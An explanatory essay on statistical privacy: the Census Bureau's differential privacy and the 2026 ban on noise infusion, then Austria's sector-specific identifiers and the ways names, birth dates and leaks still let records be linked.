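In June 2021 the bureau set a total budget of 19.61 for the redistricting data, the block-level tables that states use to draw voting districts. It assigned 17.14 to the tables about people and 2.47 to those about housing. A test version in April had used 12.2, and the bureau raised the figure after users complained about accuracy. The bureau also used a slightly looser definition of differential privacy, which allows the limit to fail with a probability of about one in ten billion.

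An ε of 17.14 is very high. It lets the probability of a result change by a factor of about 28 million, so in theory the tables could raise a one-in-a-million suspicion about Marian to 96 per cent. That is the worst case, in which an attacker could extract everything from noisy counts spread over six levels and many tables. Abowd and colleagues ran their reconstruction attack against the new system and found that the system protected people. This is good evidence that the noise works against the attack they tried, but it is experimental, and differential privacy was attractive because it would provide a proof.

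### Errors on small blocks

An error of five people makes no practical difference in a county of 50,000, but it is a quarter of the population of a block with 20 residents. The Census Bureau also added noise separately to the tables for people and homes, so they sometimes contradict each other. Michael Wines of the *New York Times* found that the 2020 census lists 14 residents on a Chicago block that consists entirely of a bend in the river.

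Such oddities do little harm when a user adds many blocks together. Removing negative numbers is more serious because it creates a systematic bias. Suppose one block has ten Native American residents and nine other blocks have none. With noise at an ε of 1, about half of the nine blocks get a negative figure. Raising those figures to zero leaves the nine blocks with an average of half a person each, or 4.5 people in all. If the program then scales all ten blocks down so that they add up to ten again, the real community appears to have about seven members, and the other three are scattered over blocks where no Native Americans live. The bureau's adjustment was more sophisticated but had the same tendency.

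Christopher Kenny, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found a bias of this kind in the April test version. It undercounted people in precincts that were mixed by race or party, and the researchers thought districts drawn from it would probably violate the rule that districts have equal populations. But Aloni Cohen, Moon Duchin and colleagues found, using reconstructed data for Texas, that mapmakers could still balance district populations and that courts could still detect racially polarised voting, which many voting-rights cases depend on.

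The teams disagree partly because of what each measured, since errors in single precincts partly cancel out in a large district. Kenny and colleagues later evaluated the system at its final, higher ε and found it about as accurate as swapping, the method the bureau used from 1990 to 2010. Swapping exchanges the records of some households with those of similar households nearby. The errors from both methods were generally no greater than other errors in the census, though they could be substantial in places with few people. Those other errors include large undercounts, which the bureau estimates at about 5 per cent for Hispanic people and about 3 per cent for Black people in 2020.

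The comparison suggests that differential privacy reduced accuracy less than its critics feared. Swapping had attracted fewer complaints partly because the bureau kept the details secret, so users could not measure the errors it caused. With differential privacy, the bureau could publish its program and the amount of noise it added.

### The lawsuits

Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the bureau from using the new method. A three-judge court refused to block it that June, and the state later dropped the case. States then drew their voting districts from the noisy data.

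In September 2025, two Republican youth groups in Florida brought a second challenge with the help of America First Legal, a conservative law group. They wanted new 2020 results without differential privacy. However, Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) points out that the state totals had no noise in them. The groups also objected to imputation, the bureau's method of estimating how many people live at places it could not reach.

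According to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, the court dismissed the case in February 2026 because the groups had missed a four-year deadline. They filed a new complaint that dropped the challenge to differential privacy and contested only imputation. The court dismissed that complaint in July because the groups had no standing to sue, and they appealed to the Supreme Court. In the Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the Trump administration asked the justices to uphold the dismissal. The appeal was still pending in mid-October, according to Pedroso's (2026) *NRF-Supported Voters Call on SCOTUS to Reject Conservative Legal Effort*, a statement from the group directing the case against the plaintiffs. The Supreme Court's decision is unlikely to settle whether the bureau may use differential privacy.

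### The ban on noise

By then the administration had ended the practice. On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) declared that "any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies". The bureau must instead coarsen its figures, for example by rounding them or combining small areas. It may withhold (suppress) figures only as a last resort.

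The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that the ban covers swapping and the publication of synthetic data as well as differential privacy, so the bureau can't return to its 2010 method. The order applies to new products, not to the published 2020 tables. Research papers may still use noise if they carry a disclaimer that the views are the researchers' own.

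Two of the bureau's leaders defended the order at a statistics conference in August. According to *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026), they argued that noise changes the published numbers in ways that are hard to explain to users, and that the balance between accuracy and confidentiality is a policy choice. Both points are fair, and a town that needs to know how many children it has will reasonably object to a figure that the bureau altered on purpose. But besides setting a balance, the order forbids some of the tools for achieving it. Several people in the audience objected that this was a technical decision for the bureau's experts.

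It is also questionable whether the alternatives are more accurate, since rounding also introduces error and withholding a figure leaves users with nothing. North Carolina OSBM (2026), the state's budget office, explains that the bureau developed noise methods from the 1970s onwards so that it could publish more about small places.

Coarsening can also fail. Suppose the census office rounds the averages for the block of three people to the nearest ten, so that 44 becomes 40, 51 becomes 50 and 24 becomes 20. This hides the exact ages, but the man can be no older than 45 and the white resident no younger than 55, so the white resident must still be the older of the two women. Anyone with the broker's list could still work out the race of all three. The office could coarsen the figures further, but it would have no single measure like ε of how much all its tables together reveal.

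George Cook, the bureau's acting director, said at the conference that Title 13, the census law, still prohibits publishing anything that would let people re-identify respondents, including by reconstruction. He and his colleague acknowledged that AI tools make the risk of re-identification harder to estimate. Without noise, the bureau will have to either publish less to comply with Title 13 or publish the same detail as before and give people less protection. In their *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), the Population Association of America and four other groups expect "less privacy for our personal information, or less usable data, or both".

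### Plans for 2030

The bureau had planned the 2030 census assuming it would use noise. It now intends to release sample tables in mid-2027, based on a simulated population so that outsiders can compare the protected figures with the originals. Public comments will inform the final design.

The redistricting data will probably lose the most detail. The bureau last published such data without noise in 1980. Those tables had less detail on race and no count of people old enough to vote, and they covered individual blocks only in some areas. Abowd, who has left the bureau, told NPR that coarsening was guaranteed to reduce the detail drastically and that most political mapmakers would probably find the result unusable. He is not neutral, because he designed the system that the order abolished. But the bureau's leaders also warned about the limits of the 1980 tables, and Johnson and Bowen, in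 *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, write that the bureau has called the 1980 standards insufficient.

Small communities will suffer most from coarser data. Beth Jarosz, of Georgetown University, told NPR that the bureau might be unable to publish some figures for counties with a couple of hundred people. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* quotes a bureau official at the August conference who said that small groups are the hardest to protect and "the ones who get hurt the most by disclosure avoidance". The noise added in 2020 also affected small groups most, but a noisy figure for a small tribe can still be useful when combined with figures for other areas or years, which is impossible if the figure is missing.

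Leaked plans for 2030 go further and, according to Jarosz and colleagues, cite the order as a reason to leave race, ethnicity and sexual orientation off the census form. Omitting these questions would be the surest way to keep the information confidential, but without data on race, voters would find it much harder to show that a district map discriminates against them.

In August the Census Bureau indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year results of the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey of income, housing and work. It will phase noise out of the survey's five-year figures by 2029. Some employment statistics will keep their noise for now, because 12 states required it when they agreed to share their data.

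A later administration could revoke the order before 2030, but it would have little time to revive the old system, since the bureau has already redirected its research and lost staff to federal workforce cuts.

### Records that still have names

Differential privacy protects people only from being exposed by the statistics an agency publishes. It does not protect them when one agency passes their named records to another, as the Social Security Administration does through SAVE. It also leaves facts about groups visible, because useful tables have to show where large communities live.

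The Census Bureau's own history includes both problems. During the Second World War it gave the army counts of Japanese Americans in small areas, which helped the army remove them from the West Coast. The researchers William Seltzer and Margo Anderson found that in 1943 it also gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans living around Washington. Noise would hardly have changed the counts for neighbourhoods where hundreds of Japanese Americans lived, and it would not have affected the list of names.

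A wartime law had temporarily allowed the bureau to hand over the names, which Title 13 now forbids. But if the 2030 census asks about citizenship, DHS could use the Supreme Court's reasoning about section 1373 in the SAVE case to argue it is entitled to each person's answer, with the name and address attached.

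## Austria's sector-specific identifiers: keeping records apart by design

A tax office can't add random noise to its files, because it needs to know what each person earned. Austria tries to protect such files by making them hard to join. Under its E-Government Act, in force since 2004, each area of government identifies the same person by a different number, and only one office, the SourcePIN Register Authority, can translate between the numbers. This part of the design works, but public services also receive each user's name and birth date, which can be used to join two files almost as well as a shared number.

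### How one person gets many numbers

Eva Gruber, an invented teacher in Graz, pays income tax and sees a psychiatrist. All her identifiers start from the number of her entry in Austria's central population register. Theuermann (2019), in *Austrian E-Government Infrastructure*, goes through the calculation with an example:

1. The authority converts the 12-digit register number, 000247681888, into a binary value five bytes long.
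2. It writes this value three times and adds one secret byte, which makes 16 bytes.
3. It encrypts the 16 bytes with Triple-DES, a long-established cipher, using a key that only the authority knows. This gives the source number, Qq03dPrgcHsx3G0lKSH6SQ==.
4. It adds the code for an area of government, such as BW for building and housing.
5. It scrambles the result with a hash function called SHA-1. This gives j/NxdRQhp+tNyE9WhHdBSYuy3hA=, the number that housing offices store.

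A different code in step 4 produces an unrelated number, so Eva's tax number and health number have nothing visible in common. To get from one to the other, an official would have to recover her source number by reversing the hash, which nobody knows a practical way to do, and then repeat the last two steps with another code.

The encryption in step 3 prevents anyone without the key from working out which source numbers exist. If the authority only hashed the register number, anyone who knew the method could try all one trillion possible 12-digit numbers until one produced Eva's tax number. California's hashed phone numbers have this weakness.

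Every company counts as an area of its own. A-SIT Plus' *ID Austria Technisches Whitepaper* (2021), which describes the national login service, explains that the calculation uses the company's register number in place of a government code. Eva's bank and her insurer therefore can't compare customers by these numbers either. The law, reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 12 E-GovG Schutz der Stammzahl natürlicher Personen*, also bars anyone from permanently storing the source number unencrypted and allows only the authority or a body acting for it to calculate identifiers.

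### When one office needs to ask another

Suppose the tax office is entitled to ask a social insurance office whether Eva received sick pay. It asks the authority for her social insurance number, and the authority sends the number encrypted so that only the insurance office, and not the tax office, can read it. The tax office forwards the encrypted number with its question, and the insurance office decrypts it and finds her record.

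JUSLINE's *§ 13 E-GovG Weitere Garantien zum Schutz von bPK* also requires the authority to mix varying data into the encryption, so that the encrypted number reveals nothing about the person. If Eva's encrypted number were always the same, two offices could store it and use it as a shared number without decrypting it.

Whether the tax office should get an answer still depends on purpose limitation and on the laws that govern each office.

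### The case against one number for life

In the United States, by contrast, the same Social Security number appears in Marian Holt's tax file and credit header, and may also appear in her voter registration. This is why SAVE could check whole voter rolls so easily. A leak also does lasting damage, because people normally keep the number for life. In 2017 hackers took the names, addresses and Social Security numbers of 143 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax.

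Palakodety (2025), in *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers*, argues that governments should phase out identity numbers that people keep for life and use across many institutions, including India's Aadhaar. The designers of these numbers assumed that only a few trusted institutions would hold them, that linking files would need consent or a court order, and that leaks could be contained. But laws now require people to give the same number to employers, banks and hospitals, and large breaches are common. AI tools can read numbers from scanned forms, and a language model may memorise a number in its training data and repeat it later.

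The argument about reuse and breaches is convincing even without AI. The danger from memorisation seems smaller, since a stolen table of names and numbers would be far more useful to a criminal than whatever a model happened to repeat.

Palakodety's proposed replacement goes further than Austria's system. Each person would generate a private collection of numbers and give a different one to each organisation. If an organisation wanted proof, the person's device would show mathematically that the number belonged to someone on an official list, without revealing who. No authority could then translate between Eva's numbers. But neither an epidemiologist nor a fraud investigator could use them to link her work history to her medical record without her help. The proposal is also only an outline.

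In defence of universal numbers, ZAS (2025), the Swiss office that manages the country's social insurance number, points out that knowing someone's number doesn't give access to any database. This is a good answer to fears of identity theft, provided that no bank treats the number as a password, but people who already have access to two databases can still use the number to link the records in them. A shared number also prevents false matches, such as between two women called Eva Gruber. The Austrian system keeps this advantage within each area of government, and between areas when the authority translates one area's identifier into another's.

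### Names and birth dates join the files anyway

In 2017 the Swiss justice office and data protection commissioner asked the computer scientist David Basin whether separate numbers for each sector would be safer than the social insurance number, which more than 14,000 organisations were using. Basin (2017), in *Risk Analysis on Different Usages of the Swiss AHV Number*, reported that first name and surname alone singled out 76 per cent of the 9.3 million people in the national database. Adding the birth date raised this to more than 99.98 per cent, leaving fewer than 1,900 people who shared all three details with someone else.

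Basin concluded that replacing the number would achieve little while names and birth dates stayed in the same files. The same objection applies to Austria. In an example from Zefferer's *ID Austria and eIDAS-based Cross-Border Authentication* (2025), a health service and a finance service receive different numbers for the same man, but both also receive his first name, surname and date of birth. The login page of oesterreich.gv.at, the government's main portal, lists the same details among the data it passes on.

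The national login service takes these details from state registers, so both services should usually get the same spelling. Someone with both files could then join them in a spreadsheet. Where the spellings differ, a program like Splink can use the partial matches to estimate whether two records belong to the same person.

To keep two files apart, their holders therefore have to deal with much more than the number.

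| What the files contain | How it joins them | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Name, birth date, address | Singles out almost everyone | Move it to a separate contact file on another computer |
| Phone number, email address, bank account | Often belongs to one person | Move it to the contact file, or encrypt it with a different key in each office |
| Exact dates and rare events | Can match a news report or another file | Coarsen them in copies for research, and restrict access to the originals |
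| Free text | A language model can extract clues | Keep it out of shared copies |

Basin recommended the separate contact file. A thief who broke into a clinic's medical records would find only numbers, and would have to break into a second, better protected computer to learn the names. Patients could identify themselves with a card. But a clinic has to send letters and phone people, so staff would constantly need to look up names, and each lookup could be misused. Switzerland's electronic patient records show how hard it is to keep names separate. The records had their own numbers, but names remained in the indexes and local files, and some documents still included the social insurance number.

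The Swiss patient numbers have one advantage over Austria's, which is that the link between a person and a record can be permanently deleted. The Swiss office generates the numbers at random and keeps a table of which number belongs to whom. If it deletes Eva's row, and her record contains no other identifying details, nobody can connect the record to her again, whereas Austria's authority could recalculate her number at any time. However, a thief who stole the Swiss table could match the numbers to people without any key, unless the office had also encrypted them.

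### Three leaks of Austrian records

Several leaks have exposed Austrians' names and birth dates. In May 2020 a seller on a criminal forum offered millions of records from GIS, the company that collected Austria's broadcasting fee, according to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Inhabitant of Almere (25) suspected of international data theft and trafficking* (2023). Digital Trends reports that the records included the name, sex, address and birth date "of presumably every citizen", in the words of the Austrian police. ITPro's *Dutch hacker steals data from virtually entire population of Austria* traces the leak to a contractor's employee, who had used the real data in a test and left the database online unprotected. Anyone with a copy has the same kind of data for the whole of Austria that Latanya Sweeney bought for one American city.

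That same month the government took a public register offline after people warned publicly that its data could be misused. EDRi's *Austria's biggest privacy scandal* (2020) reports that personal data on at least a million people had been online unprotected for years. The register listed businesses and other bodies missing from the ordinary company registers, including many sole traders, and often gave their home addresses. Schramböck (2020), the minister responsible, told parliament that it had contained 1,355,889 natural persons. She denied a data breach, arguing that a regulation required the register to be public. That may be correct in law, but anyone who copied the addresses can still use them. The SourcePIN Register Authority, which also guards the secret numbers, ran the register.

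The third leak exposed medical data. *Zeitleiste für den EMS-Skandal*, a timeline by the Austrian digital-rights group epicenter.works, describes a security hole in the national system for reporting infectious diseases, including HIV and Covid-19. An unknown number of people could see and add entries for months in 2021. The system was also connected to the entire population register, including the blocked addresses of stalking victims.

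None of these accounts mentions a stolen source number or key. The identifier system may never have failed, but in each case the leaked data identified people without it.

### Linking files without revealing names

Researchers often need linked files but don't need to know who is in them. In 2009, Rainer Schnell and colleagues proposed a way to compare names in encoded form, without revealing them, using Bloom filters, which are rows of zeros and ones. The holder of each file splits a name into pairs of letters. For each pair, the holder uses a hash function with a secret key to pick perhaps 20 positions in a row of 1,000 zeros and changes them to ones. Similar names share many letter pairs, so they produce similar rows.

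"Marian" and "Marion" each have seven pairs, counting the start and end of the word, and they share five. Their similarity is therefore 2 × 5/(7 + 7), or about 0.71, and comparing the two rows gives nearly the same answer. An ordinary hash would make the names look unrelated. Schnell and colleagues found that linking encoded names worked about as well as linking readable ones.

But the encoding preserves patterns that can reveal names. Gruber is Austria's most common surname, so the most frequent row in a column of Austrian surnames probably stands for Gruber. An attacker who guesses this learns which positions belong to "ub", "be" and "er", and can start to recognise Huber. Researchers have published attacks of this kind, which don't need the secret key, since 2011. The file holders can make attacks harder by encoding name, birth date and address together in one row, since few people share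 all three. They can also add random errors, but this makes the matching less accurate.

Private set intersection reveals less. Suppose a cancer registry and a chemical company want to know which workers became ill. Each scrambles its own list with a secret key, then uses the same key to scramble the other's scrambled list. The order of the keys doesn't change the result, so two entries match only if the originals were identical. Neither side can read the other's unmatched entries.

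The method is fast enough for whole populations. In 2022 Srinivasan Raghuraman and Peter Rindal compared two lists of about a million entries in 0.37 seconds. But basic versions find only exact matches. At the illustrative error rates used earlier for Splink, exact matching on first name, surname and birth date would find about 83 per cent of the people in both files. The method also depends on each side submitting an honest list. If the company submitted the leaked GIS records instead of its staff list, it would learn the name of nearly every patient in the registry.

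OpenSAFELY is a research platform that lets scientists analyse English medical records without moving them. Scientists write their program using invented patient records, then send it to the data centre where the real ones are stored. They get back only summary tables, which staff check first because even a summary table can reveal details about individuals. The platform publishes a log of the programs it has run. In 2020, researchers used it to study deaths from Covid-19 among 17 million adults without seeing any patient's record.

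These methods are little use to a benefits office that has to write to a particular claimant. But they could have addressed some of the objections to a bill to open government registers to researchers, which Sebastian Kurz proposed as Austrian chancellor. epicenter.works' *Register research turned privacy disaster* accepted that research is important but objected to "unchecked access" to sensitive data.

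### What conversion costs

Germany considered Austria's model in 2020 and rejected it. The government planned to put each person's tax number into more than 50 registers, and argued that separate numbers would be too complex and take too much time and money. Sorge (2020), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung und Verwendung einer Identifikationsnummer*, told parliament that the government had given no evidence for these claims. The bill already provided for intermediaries to pass messages between offices, and they could also translate the numbers at little extra cost. Germany went ahead with the tax number anyway. The country is due to modernise a first group of 51 registers by 2028, according to Bundesdruckerei, the state printing company. Switzerland also extended its universal number despite Basin's warning. droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act of 18 June 2010 on the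 Unique Business Identification Number* (2010) records an amendment on authorities' systematic use of the number, in force since January 2022.

Sorge is probably right that translating numbers would have been cheap, but Basin's analysis suggests that new numbers alone would have protected people very little. The expensive part is moving names out of thousands of working files and changing how staff use them, which Austria hasn't done either.

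### Who controls the translation

The authority's key can connect every file in the country, so it matters who holds it. The authority was part of Austria's independent data protection regulator until December 2018, when parliament moved it to a government ministry. A-SIT Plus reported in 2021 that the interior ministry, which is also responsible for the police, ran the register of source numbers on the authority's behalf.

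The login service creates another central record. Zefferer points out that its operator can see every login, and so could tell that Eva visited a health service on Tuesday and the tax portal on Wednesday. Under a 2024 EU regulation, people will be able to store proof of identity on their phones and show it directly to a service, which should prevent most of this tracking.

Outside checks on the authority have been weak. *Stammzahlenregisterbehördenverordnung 2022* (Fachathaler and Lohninger, 2022) examined a draft regulation on how the authority should work. The draft required logs of requests but did not require anyone to check them. If the details an office submitted matched several people, the authority could send it the records of up to five of them, although at most one could be the person sought. Sorge recommended independent intermediaries, perhaps one in each German state, with hardware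 that could translate identifiers only between the pairs of offices the law allowed.

Even an honest authority has to follow the law, which a government can change. A minister sets the boundaries between areas of government by regulation. Section 9 of the act requires the minister to keep incompatible uses in different areas (JUSLINE), but if a minister merged health with social insurance, both would use the same number for each person. Parliament could also order the authority to translate the identifiers in entire files, which would take a computer less than a minute for nine million people.

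The authority is still an obstacle that didn't exist for SAVE. The US agencies needed only an agreement with each other, because the same number was already in both sets of files. An Austrian government would have to give an order to the authority, a third office whose staff could object or make the order public. But a government that already had access to both files could skip the authority and match the records on names and birth dates.
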